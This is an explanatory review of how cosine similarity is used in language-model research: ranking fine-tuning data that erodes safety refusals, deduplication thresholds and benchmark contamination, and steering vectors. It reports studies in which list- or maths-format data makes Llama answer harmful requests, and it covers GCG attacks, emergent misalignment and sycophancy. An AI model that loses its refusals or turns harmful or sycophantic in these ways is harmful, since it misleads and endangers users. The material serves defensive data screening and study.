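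He and colleagues' final score for an example is its average gradient cosine with harmful answers minus its average with safe answers to the same requests. To test the rankings, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and measured how many of 520 harmful requests it then answered in full. The model answered none of them before fine-tuning.

| How the 100 examples were chosen | Alpaca | Dolly |
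|---|---|---|
| At random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Highest hidden-state cosine with harmful examples | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Highest gradient score, harmful minus safe | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Lowest gradient score, harmful minus safe | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| Highest gradient cosine, harmful only | 46.6% | 4.9% |
| Lowest gradient cosine, harmful only | 53.1% | 47.9% |

Both methods beat random selection by a wide margin. But gradient cosine with harmful examples alone produced a useless ranking, since the examples at the bottom did more damage than those at the top. Subtracting the cosine with safe answers fixed this. The score is then the dot product of g(z) with the difference between the average harmful and average safe gradients, so anything the two averages share cancels out, including the contribution of the requests. The score therefore predicts whether training on z favours harmful answers over refusals.

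List-format examples had an average gradient cosine of 0.05 with the harmful examples, while random samples averaged −0.04. This difference is large compared with the variation between random samples, as the averages of five such samples had a standard deviation of only 0.003, even though a cosine of 0.05 would normally suggest no relationship. A threshold copied from text embeddings would have been too high to detect the difference.

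### How much of this is format?

All the Alpaca examples that hidden-state cosine ranked highest were lists or bullet points. The gradient method's selections were more varied, but they also contained a disproportionate share of lists and mathematics. He et al. therefore tried selecting by format alone. The model answered 39.4% of the harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 random list examples, and 56.3% after fine-tuning on 100 random maths examples. Rewriting the answers in a random selection of examples as lists raised the figure from 13.0% to 55.5%.

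Changing the format therefore reproduces about three quarters of the increase from random selection to hidden-state cosine. Selecting by cosine still had an effect beyond format, because the lists it chose were considerably worse than random lists. The gradient method's advantage over random maths examples is less certain, because the ten-point gap is about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

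In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) clustered the examples by the similarity of their hidden states, without using any harmful text as a reference. Random examples from a cluster of list-format questions did more damage than the examples that He and colleagues' method had ranked as most similar to harmful ones. The result was similar on the Dolly dataset.

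If hidden-state cosine mainly detects format, it should do poorly on data whose format hardly varies, such as the school maths problems in GSM8K. He and colleagues found that its ranking was reversed on GSM8K. The model answered 18.3% of harmful requests after training on the top 100 examples and 47.3% after training on the bottom 100. The gradient score still worked, with 53.4% for the top 100 and 19.4% for the bottom 100. Training on the gradient score's bottom 100 also left the model about as accurate at maths as training on a random 100 (19.2% compared with 21.0%), so a developer could have used that ranking to keep the useful data and avoid much of the harm.

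The rankings also carried over to other models. Examples that He and colleagues chose with Llama-2-7B-Chat weakened the safety of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B more than random examples did. This helps with screening data, but it also fits the format explanation, since a list has the same format whichever model is trained on it.

### Does removing the flagged examples help?

Training on the 100 worst examples is an artificial test, because a screening tool has to remove a small part of a large dataset and leave a safer model behind. *DataShield* (2026) tests this by removing the riskiest 20% of 10,000 examples from Alpaca and Dolly. The two methods that did best overall both use hidden states. DataShield's own method uses a projection onto a direction that separates compliant answers from refusals, and *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) measures similarity to both safe and unsafe examples.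 (Persona vectors, which some monitors use, are directions similar to DataShield's.) Like He and colleagues' gradient score, both methods have a safe reference as well as an unsafe one. The need for screening varied a lot between models, since training on all the Alpaca examples barely affected Llama 3 but severely weakened Qwen2.5.

In the largest test, *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compressed the gradients of all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, an open dataset for training assistants. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, measured by dot product rather than cosine. They then trained models on the rest and attacked them with GCG, a program that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. The attack's success rate was up to 22% lower than after training on the full dataset. Filtering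 with a language model as judge, or with He and colleagues' gradient method, helped less. The models' general abilities mostly stayed the same or improved.

Reddy and colleagues also ran the best available control for format and topic, using emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, and scored each by how similar its gradient was to those of the fine-tuned model's harmful answers. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time with a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time with a Qwen model (chance is 50%). Because the two kinds of code looked alike, format can't explain much of the difference in their scores. But the examples removed from Tulu 3 had recognisable patterns, such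 as failed tool calls and arithmetic in story form, so a simple format filter might have caught some of them.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, doubt that a few bad examples are the main problem. They compared fine-tuning examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, examples with little conflict, and random ones. All three groups weakened refusals to a similar degree, sometimes with just 100 examples. They argue that the model still recognises harmful requests after fine-tuning, but that changes in its last layers stop this recognition from producing a refusal, and that ordinary data can cause those changes. If they are right, removing the conflicting examples wouldn't be enough to keep a model safe.

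### Should safety data differ from later training data?

Hsiung and colleagues applied cosine similarity at an earlier stage, to the safety data that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. They suspected that safety training fails more easily if its examples resemble the later fine-tuning data. Starting from Llama-2-7B without safety training, they ranked about 7,700 safety examples by their average cosine similarity to the fine-tuning data, again using the raw hidden state at the last token. They trained separate models on the 5,000 most similar examples, the 5,000 least similar and a random 5,000. They then fine-tuned each model and measured the share of harmful answers it gave to a standard set of unsafe prompts.

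| Later fine-tuning data | Most similar 5,000 | Random 5,000 | Least similar 5,000 | All 7,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| Dialogue summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| List examples | 74.3% | 72.7% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| Explicitly harmful examples | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 64.0% |

The least similar safety data gave the best result among the three subsets in three of the four rows, but the differences are small for a test with a few hundred prompts. Hsiung and colleagues report gaps of up to 10.33 points. One of these gaps came from Llama-2-13B after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries. Before that fine-tuning, the model with the most similar safety data already gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the one with the least similar data. With 1,000 safety examples and Alpaca on the 7B model, the random subset did worst,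 although the most similar subset was expected to.

Cosine similarity may be part of the problem. An example's average cosine with a dataset equals the dot product of its normalized vector with the mean of the dataset's normalized vectors. When a common offset dominates the hidden states, that mean points along the offset for almost any dataset. The ranking would then mostly separate typical safety examples from unusual ones, and would select much the same examples for every fine-tuning task. One could test this by measuring how much the selections for different tasks overlap, or by subtracting the offset before computing the cosines. Comparisons with subsets chosen by topic, format or token count would also help show whether the cosine matters.

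The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. On Alpaca, choosing the least similar 5,000 examples instead of a random 5,000 lowered the share of harmful answers by 1.7 points, while keeping all 7,700 lowered it by 9. The full set did better than the selected subsets in every row of the table. But when Hsiung and colleagues also mixed some safety examples into the fine-tuning data, the least similar 5,000 beat the full set on all four tasks, by 0.7 to 4.3 points.

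## Can cosine similarity find duplicates without deleting what matters?

Cosine similarity between text embeddings is good for finding possible duplicates but poor for deciding which ones are safe to delete. Deduplication is a more demanding use of the measure than data selection because it relies on a fixed threshold instead of a ranking. The risk of deleting important examples is greatest for safety data, where two nearly identical requests may need opposite answers.

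### How SemDeDup works

Data collected from the web contain many near-copies. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), which describes models trained on video, gives the usual reasons for removing them: the remaining data are more balanced, training is more efficient, and the model is less likely to memorise particular examples. Searching for identical text misses reworded copies. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, introduced a widely used method for catching these, which NVIDIA's documentation for its own version breaks into five steps:

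1. An encoder turns each document into a vector.
2. The k-means algorithm sorts the vectors into k clusters, placing each vector with the nearest cluster centre.
3. The program computes the cosine between every two vectors in the same cluster.
4. It marks pairs above a threshold as duplicates.
5. It keeps one document from each group of duplicates and deletes the rest.

In *SemDeDup* (2023), Abbas and colleagues removed half of LAION, a large set of captioned web images, with little loss of performance, which roughly halved the training time. They also reported better performance on data unlike the training set, and an improvement over earlier methods on C4, a collection of web text. These results are good evidence that much web data is redundant for average performance, but weaker evidence that each deleted item was a duplicate, because deleting a few rare but important examples hardly changes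 an average.

Developers have since applied the approach to other kinds of data. The Cosmos developers sorted their videos into 10,000 clusters and deleted about 30% of the training data, keeping the highest-resolution copy from each set of duplicates. Choosing which copy to keep is harder for texts, since two texts whose similarity is above the threshold may differ in content.

The last step can even delete a text whose similarity to the kept text is well below the threshold, because high similarity is not transitive. Suppose a program links a to b and b to c, each at a cosine of 0.9, and keeps only a. It will delete c, even though the cosine between a and c may be only 0.62.

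### Five billion pairs

A set of n texts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100,000 texts make about 5 billion. A cosine similarity threshold that wrongly matches one pair in 10 million would produce about 500 wrong matches. If the data also contain 1,000 pairs of true duplicates and the threshold catches them all, a third of its matches are wrong.

The problem gets worse as the dataset grows. At the same error rate, a trial run on 10,000 texts would produce about 5 wrong pairs, and a run on a million texts would produce 50,000. If each wrong pair causes one text to be wrongly deleted, the loss rises from 0.05% of the dataset to 5%. A threshold that looks safe in a small trial can therefore delete a much larger share of the texts in the full run.

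Clustering saves computation but does little to prevent wrong deletions. With 100 equal clusters of 1,000 texts each, the program compares about 50 million pairs instead of 5 billion. Most of the 500 wrong pairs probably remain, because k-means puts similar vectors together and most of the pairs it skips have cosines too low to reach the threshold. The error rate among the compared pairs therefore rises to nearly one in 100,000. Clustering also misses true duplicates that fall into different clusters.

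Real clusters vary widely in size. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a pipeline for cleaning web text, reports highly redundant clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of documents. A cluster of 300,000 documents contains about 45 billion pairs to compare, so clustering saves much less computation than it would if all clusters were the same size. Most matches in these highly redundant clusters may well be correct, since up to 99.96% of their documents are duplicates.

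### Where should the threshold go?

*CuraWeb* gives 0.95 as an example of the fixed threshold that existing methods apply to text embeddings. Other published thresholds go as low as 0.5, partly because the tasks differ. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) generates new versions of school maths problems and discards any that are too close to the original or to each other. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) compares 118,112 claims to find those that several fact-checking organisations have investigated. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) splits sentences into separate claims and removes repeats. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searches training data for disguised copies of test questions.

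| Source | Vectors | Threshold | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Word counts | 0.85 | Convention |
| Altuncu and colleagues, across organisations | SBERT embeddings | 0.88 | 95% precision on labelled pairs |
| Altuncu and colleagues, within one organisation | SBERT embeddings | 0.95 | Manual review |
| Tran and colleagues | BGE-large embeddings | 0.92 | Share of claims flagged at several thresholds |
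| Spiesberger and colleagues | Llama-embed-nemotron-8B embeddings | 0.5–0.6 | Measured rate of true duplicates |

Singh and colleagues defend 0.85 as a widely recognised cut-off and a conservative one for modern embeddings, but they apply it to word counts, whose cosine measures shared vocabulary. In their own comparison, problems with only the names and numbers changed tended to be closer to the originals than paraphrases were when measured by word counts, but the paraphrases were closest when measured by text embeddings. The same threshold could therefore delete different problems depending on which vectors are used.

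The 0.88 threshold has better support. Altuncu and colleagues hand-labelled 1,000 pairs, drawn evenly across cosines from 0.75 upwards, and found that 95% of those above 0.88 made the same claim. The even sampling probably makes this figure too high. In real data, pairs usually become rarer as the cosine rises, so a larger share of the matches lies just above the threshold than in the sample, and mistakes are most common there.

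For example, suppose 75% of pairs scoring between 0.88 and 0.90 are true matches, as are 99% of those above 0.90. In a sample spread evenly across scores, one sixth of the pairs are in the lower band, so precision is 95%. If half of the pairs matched in the full dataset are in that band, precision falls to 87%. Altuncu and colleagues did not check the matches in the full dataset by hand, and they expect some to be wrong. Their stricter threshold of 0.95 within one organisation makes sense, because there they deleted matching claims instead of giving them a shared label.

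Tran and colleagues show why there may be no threshold that catches every repeat without deleting distinct claims. Lowering their threshold from 0.92 to 0.80 raised the share of claims marked as repeats by 10 to 11 percentage points, but the extra matches included distinct claims such as "X was born in 1921" and "X reigned from 1927". A threshold of 0.95 missed real repeats such as "X said Y" and "According to X, Y", which have cosines of 0.93 to 0.95. But "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution" have a cosine of about 0.94, so a threshold low enough to catch the repeats at 0.93 would delete one of these distinct claims.

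How often this happens is unclear. Tran and colleagues report that 0.1% of 200 manually checked matches were false positives, but a single false positive among 200 matches would be 0.5%, so either the percentage or the sample size is wrong.

The same threshold can also have different effects with different encoders. When Tran and colleagues measured repeats with a smaller encoder, MiniLM, the share of repeats changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. But when they used E5-base for the program's internal decisions, the share of outputs that passed all its checks fell from 90% to 45%, even though the quality of the final claims stayed the same. They attribute the drop to the threshold. The related encoder E5-large gives even random pairs high cosines, so distinct claims may well reach 0.92 more easily with E5-base.

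*CuraWeb* replaces the hard cut-off with a weighted vote for pairs whose cosine similarity is between 0.90 and 1.00, and reports that this keeps more of the useful technical documents. The vote makes borderline deletions less abrupt, but someone still has to choose the range and the weights for each encoder and task.

### Test questions in disguise

The best evidence on what a given cosine similarity means comes from Spiesberger and colleagues, who searched training data for test questions. If a model has trained on a test's questions, its score overstates its ability. Developers usually look for shared strings of words, but this method misses training examples that teach the same solution in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question.

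They embedded a 1% sample of the pretraining data for Olmo 3, an open language model, and all of the data for its later instruction training. For each problem in two programming benchmarks, MBPP and CodeForces, they took the 0.1% of training texts with the highest cosines. A language model then judged a sample of these candidates. Across 128,408 pairs, the share of true duplicates rose with the cosine:

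- Below 0.35, fewer than 1% were duplicates.
- Between 0.4 and 0.7, the share rose steeply.
- Above 0.8, between 60% and 85% were duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues suggest a practical threshold between 0.5 and 0.6, which is reasonable for a shortlist that a more accurate judge will check. A tool that automatically deleted matches above even 0.8 would be wrong on 15% to 40% of them, and it would miss every duplicate with a lower cosine.

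The useful range is so low partly because the definition of a duplicate is broad. One MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a binary string. Its duplicate in the training data is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list, which the same algorithm can do. In a sample of confirmed duplicates, 43% for MBPP and 63% for CodeForces had an identical algorithm but a different problem statement. Spiesberger and colleagues caught only 0.20% of the confirmed MBPP duplicates when they used another encoder, UniXcoder, with a threshold of 0.8.

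These duplicates can inflate test scores. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The model's accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Training on the texts with the highest cosines to MuSR questions, none of which were duplicates, left accuracy between 65% and 69%, so a high cosine alone was not enough to inflate the score. In a more realistic test, with four duplicates of each question per 10,000 training examples, three models still scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the unseen half than models trained on clean data.

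Instead of a threshold, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a small model trained to judge pairs. Their version for MBPP found 89% of the duplicates in a validation set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the other pairs. It still benefits from a shortlist based on cosine similarity, because about 40% of the MBPP candidates in the top 0.1% were duplicates, compared with roughly 4 in 10,000 among all training texts. At the same error rates, about 99% of the model's matches would be correct on the shortlist, but only about 5% on the full data. (The second figure is pessimistic, since most unrelated texts are easier to reject than the near misses in the validation set.)

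The shortlist has to be long, though. Only 28% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, while 76% had one among their 100 closest matches in at least one of the training datasets.

### Near-twins in safety data

Safety training often needs requests that are close in wording but call for different answers. Here is a constructed example:

- "How do I open my car without the key?" The right answer explains how.
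- "How do I open my neighbour's car without the key?" The right answer is a refusal.

If the training data contain only the second request, "open a car without the key" predicts a refusal just as well as "neighbour's" does, and the model may learn to refuse both requests. If the data contain only the first, the model may learn to help with both. It needs both requests to learn which difference matters, but a program that compares only the requests may treat them as duplicates and delete one. The usual thresholds are unlikely to prevent this, since even a negation barely lowers the cosine.

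Such a loss could easily go unnoticed. Suppose a safety dataset has 10,000 examples, including 1,000 pairs of near-twins, and the program deletes one example from each pair. It removes only 10% of the data but destroys all 1,000 contrasts. Deleting 10% of the examples at random would leave about 810 contrasts intact. The average refusal rate might hardly change after the program's deletions, since the model could refuse more harmless requests and fewer harmful ones.

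None of the work on thresholds by Singh, Altuncu, Tran, Spiesberger and their colleagues tests this directly. The studies cover maths problems, factual claims and programming problems, and none trains a model on safety data before and after deduplication. The John Smith claims are the closest evidence, so the risk is plausible but its size is unknown.

A simple precaution is to compare only examples that call for the same behaviour. The program would then never compare the two car requests, which have different labels, but it could still remove repeated refusals of the same request. In preference data, the contrast is between two answers to one prompt, so a program should keep or delete both together. If the examples have no labels, a person or a language model can check each match before anything is deleted. In the earlier calculation, 100,000 texts produced 1,500 matches, few enough to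 check them all.

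## Does cosine similarity predict whether a steering vector will work?

Cosine similarity predicts fairly well which behaviours a steering vector can change, provided it compares the individual hidden-state differences that make up the vector. When those differences point in similar directions, the vector tends to shift the model's answers more. However, most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and the differences can also align for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

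### From paired answers to a slope

Panickssery and colleagues call their way of building and adding steering vectors contrastive activation addition. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example in which a question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and the behaviour is a preference for immediate rewards. One copy of the prompt ends with the letter for the 10 dollars, and the other with the letter for the 100 dollars. A few hundred such pairs give the steering vector v. While the model answers new questions, a hidden state h at the chosen layer becomes

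h + λv

where λ is the strength, which can be negative. Panickssery and colleagues found that large strengths made the text worse, so the usable range is limited.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, summarise the effect of steering as a single number, the steerability. They measure the model's preference as the pre-softmax score of the matching answer token minus that of the opposite one. They average this preference over the test questions at each of seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fit a straight line to the averages. The steerability is the slope of that line. For example, if the average preference is −1 at strength −1, 0.5 at strength 0 and 2 at strength 1, the steerability is 1.5.

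The slope of a line fitted across steering strengths can hide the effect of adding the vector. When Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B Chat for sycophancy, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.56 at strength −1, 0.63 without steering and 0.60 at strength 1. A line through these points slopes slightly upwards, even though adding the vector made sycophancy less likely than no steering. The slope also ignores the starting point. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that contrastive activation addition doesn't account for how much of the behaviour is already present. For example, adding 2 to the model's preference changes its answer if the preference starts at −1, but not if it starts at −5.

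### What subtraction removes and what it leaves

The hidden states (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of about 0.9998. Subtracting the part they share, (100, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are opposites with a cosine of −1. Contrastive activation addition subtracts one prompt's hidden state from another's, which removes the common offset without anyone having to estimate it, along with much else that the two prompts share, such as the subject of the question. Cosine similarity is therefore safer for comparing two of these differences than for comparing two raw hidden states.

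The subtraction does not remove unequal variance, which can push the cosine between two unrelated differences far above or below zero. If the sign along the dominant direction is random, these values cancel out over many pairs, so the average cosine is more trustworthy than any single one.

The differences also reflect the answer letter or word. If the matching answer were always "Yes", the differences would point in similar directions even if the model had no representation of the behaviour. Tan and colleagues therefore randomised which letter or word stood for the matching answer. Their vectors still worked better when the matching answer was a particular letter or word, and which one varied by dataset.

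The usual measure of agreement is the average cosine between each difference and the steering vector. It has a positive baseline because each difference is part of the average it is compared with. If n differences have equal lengths and an average cosine of p with one another, their average cosine with the steering vector is exactly

√( p + (1 − p)/n )

When the differences are unrelated (p = 0), their average cosine with the steering vector is 0.06 for 250 differences but 0.32 for ten. A high value also overstates how similar the differences are to one another. With 250 differences, an average cosine of 0.5 with the steering vector means that they have an average cosine of only about 0.25 with one another.

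### Agreement and wrong-way answers

Braun and colleagues built steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 training pairs for each, and tested them on 500 other questions. They tried seven kinds of training prompt, and the vectors from each kind moved the model's preference in the intended direction on average. But 29% to 43% of individual answers moved the wrong way, depending on the kind of prompt. The share also varied by behaviour, from 3% for some to 50% for others, and 50% is no better than a random vector would do.

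Behaviours whose differences pointed in more similar directions had larger average shifts and fewer answers that moved the wrong way. This makes sense because the method adds the same vector to every hidden state. If moving from one answer to the other takes a different direction for each question, no single vector can work for all of them.

Braun's thesis, which extends this study, shows what disagreement does to the vector's length. For the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector. For the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, because differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel when averaged. (If the differences all had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25.)

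This complicates the link with steerability, because a shorter vector changes the activations less at the same λ. Some of the correlation between agreement and slope may therefore reflect the vector's length rather than how well its direction captures the behaviour. A fairer test would scale all the steering vectors to the same length before measuring the slope. This objection applies less to the share of wrong-way answers, because shortening a vector mostly makes the shifts smaller without reversing them.

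Agreement also affects how much data a vector needs. For most behaviours, a vector built from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with one built from 500, and the more steerable behaviours passed 0.9 with fewer pairs. The 100 pairs were among the 500, so even vectors built from pure noise would have had a cosine of about 0.45.

A more stable vector doesn't always steer better. In some of Braun's training prompts, one half of each pair included an instruction that encouraged the behaviour, and the other half included one that discouraged it. The differences then agreed much more closely. When the prompts contained instructions but no answer letter, a vector built from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector for most behaviours. But these vectors steered no better than the others, probably because the contrast between the two instructions is the same in every pair and so adds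 a new common offset to the differences. Agreement can therefore help compare behaviours when the prompts follow the same format, but it's a poor way to choose between formats.

In the thesis, Braun also measured how well the hidden states for matching and opposite answers separate along the steering direction. Steering tended to work better when they separated better. Even the less steerable behaviours separated with little or no overlap along directions that classifiers had learned. This doesn't show that a better choice of direction would fix steering, because Braun fitted and tested each classifier on the same 1,000 hidden states in 4,096 dimensions, where a flat boundary can almost always separate the points however one labels them.

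### Six models and 38 datasets

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested whether agreement predicts steerability in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, using 38 multiple-choice datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. For each dataset and layer, they built a steering vector from half the questions and measured steerability on the other half.

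They compared the average cosine with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (variance of matching states + variance of opposite states)

Each variance is the total over all coordinates. The ratio is high when the two groups of hidden states are far apart compared with the spread within each group. The table gives each measure's linear correlation with steerability, followed by its rank correlation.

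| Model | Average cosine, linear | SNR, linear | Average cosine, rank | SNR, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Cosine similarity has a higher rank correlation with steering success than the signal-to-noise ratio in all six models, so there is no reason to prefer the ratio for ranking behaviours. Bhattarai and Alhanai call the ratio the best predictor, and it does have the higher linear correlation in five of the six models. Two more elaborate geometric measures did worse than both overall.

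The two measures perform similarly because they are closely related. If the two hidden states in a pair varied independently and the differences had similar lengths, the average cosine would be about √(SNR/(1 + SNR)), where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. An SNR of 0.1 would give a cosine of 0.30, and an SNR of 1 would give 0.71. The measures diverge because both states in a pair come from the same question. Subtracting one from the other cancels some of the variation between questions, while the SNR counts all of it as noise.

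Some layers and datasets are easier to steer than others, which could produce a correlation by itself. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore repeated the analysis, controlling for each in turn. When they compared datasets and controlled for the layer, average cosine had a linear correlation of 0.68 with steerability and a rank correlation of 0.71. When they compared layers and controlled for the dataset, these were 0.65 and 0.56. The signal-to-noise ratio had a linear correlation of 0.74 in both comparisons, with rank correlations of 0.72 across datasets and 0.56 across layers. Both measures therefore seem more useful for ranking behaviours than for choosing a layer.

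These correlations are probably less certain than their narrow confidence intervals suggest. Testing 38 datasets at each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers gives 1,216 combinations, but neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so they don't provide independent evidence. Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between datasets' steerability in Llama-2-7B and in Qwen-1.5-14B, so results from another model may predict steerability roughly as well as agreement does.

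The length of the steering vector may explain much of this result in some models, though it can't explain all of it. On the personality datasets, squared length alone had a linear correlation of 0.60 to 0.72 with steerability in the Qwen and Gemma models. In Qwen3 4B, it correlated more strongly than the full signal-to-noise ratio did (0.67 compared with 0.58). In the two Llama models, the linear correlation was close to zero (−0.03 and 0.12), though the rank correlations were 0.49 and 0.44.

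### A test with a known direction

Nobody knows the true direction of a behaviour in a real model, if one exists. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore made artificial hidden states by adding varying amounts of one known direction to a random mixture of 20 to 120 others. The matching examples contained more of the known direction, on average, than the opposite ones. They then built a steering vector from 400 pairs and computed its cosine with the known direction, and repeated this 6,000 times under different settings.

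Average agreement and the signal-to-noise ratio had rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.91, respectively, with how closely the steering vector matched the known direction. Both were only weakly related to the number of other directions in the mixture and unrelated to how much the directions overlapped. This supports the idea that disagreement indicates a poorly estimated direction.

But the simulation makes the task easier than it is in practice. Its two groups differ systematically only along the known direction, while groups of real prompts could also differ consistently in the wording of an instruction or the tone of the answers. The simulation also has no model whose behaviour could change, so it tests whether the vector matches the known direction, but not whether adding the vector works.

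### Beyond multiple-choice answers

Steering can make free text incoherent, which a test with two lettered options doesn't reveal. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models towards 150 concepts, from using emojis to adopting a persona, and had an AI judge label 1.4 million outputs. As the steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, because the answers stopped making sense. Overall success rates were between 11% and 23%, depending on the model and the method. A straight line fits such a curve badly, and a steep slope on multiple-choice questions might even mean that free text stops making sense at a lower strength. Bhattarai and Alhanai didn't test fluency, so agreement may predict a strong effect but not whether the text is usable.

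Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from the first few tokens of a steered answer whether the steering is weak, successful or excessive. Its inputs include cosines and lengths that compare the steered hidden states with unsteered ones. For vectors built from average differences, it scored about 0.72 on concepts it had not seen in training, where 1 is perfect. The classifier can be used to flag a particular answer, whereas agreement gives one number for a whole dataset.

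Even a consistent direction may have little effect on the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applies the unembedding to hidden states from earlier layers and measures how often the correct answer scores highest. Across 24 sets of simple questions, the best layer's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the steering effect in five models. This suggests that a direction also needs to connect to the answer tokens. The tasks all have one-word answers, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for agreement.

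That connection isn't always necessary, though. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found 10 of 72 combinations of task and model in which steering worked even though the same kind of test couldn't recover the answer at any layer. Nadaf's vectors worked best in early layers and may start a computation that produces the answer later.

A correlation also doesn't show that making the differences agree would improve steering. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tried to correct medical answers that a model got wrong after long reasoning but usually got right on other attempts. A classifier could recognise these failures from the hidden states, yet 29 steering set-ups produced almost no improvement. This is a weak counterexample because the classifier was only 71.6% accurate, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. There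 is stronger evidence from steering along a direction shared by several kinds of failure, which lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points even though the direction was meant to point towards correct answers.

Agreement also applies only to vectors built by averaging differences. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) studies directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many separate features. In a nine-billion-parameter model, features with a high cosine to some other feature tended to be harder to steer, with a correlation of −0.49. A high cosine is a bad sign here because it means two features have overlapping directions.

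Agreement's main practical advantage is that it takes almost no extra compute. Building a vector from 250 pairs takes 500 runs of the model, and those runs already provide the differences at every layer. Measuring steerability on 500 questions at seven strengths takes 3,500 runs for one layer, or 112,000 for all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. A developer can use agreement to drop unpromising behaviours first, then steer the rest on new questions and count how many answers move the wrong way.

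## Does a low cosine show that two directions do different things?

A low cosine does not show that two directions do different things, because cosine only compares where the vectors point, and a vector's effect also depends on how the rest of the model responds to it. For the same reason, a high cosine does not show that they do the same thing. Researchers often draw both conclusions from steering vectors, inferring that the model handles two behaviours separately if their vectors are nearly perpendicular and together if they are nearly parallel.

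### Angle and effect

At a small strength α, adding αv to a hidden state changes a behaviour's score by about

α (g · v)

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the hidden state, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Only the component of v along g matters. If g is (1, 0), the vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) both raise the score by α, although their cosine is −0.8. The vectors (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have a cosine of 0.98, but one raises the score and the other lowers it.

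A steering vector records how hidden states differ between two kinds of text, which may not be the direction the model responds to. The cosine between the steering vectors for two behaviours is therefore only an indirect measure of how steering with one vector affects the other behaviour. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measured both the cosines and these side effects for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for immediate rewards, in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Cosine predicted the side effects only modestly better than chance.

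In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found a much closer link between cosine and behavioural effect in a narrower test. They averaged hidden-state differences to build a vector that made Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, then made 320 variants by randomly flipping the signs of the differences before averaging. They scaled every vector so that it changed the model's outputs on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The cosine between a variant and the original vector had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the variant's effect on sycophancy. However, the variants were all mixtures of the same differences, and the test covered only one behaviour. Raj's test is closer to how researchers use cosine to argue about mechanisms, because it compares vectors built separately for different behaviours.

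### Eleven refusal directions

Earlier work had suggested that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses a request. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked for separate directions in 11 sets of prompts, covering cases such as hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. For each set, they took the mean hidden state of 32 prompts that call for a refusal and subtracted the mean of 32 harmless ones.

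In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between the 11 directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92 and were typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Directions built from different samples of the same category had average cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99. Some categories had fewer than 64 prompts, so their samples probably overlapped, which would inflate these averages somewhat. But the gap between the same-category and cross-category cosines is far too large for sampling noise to explain.

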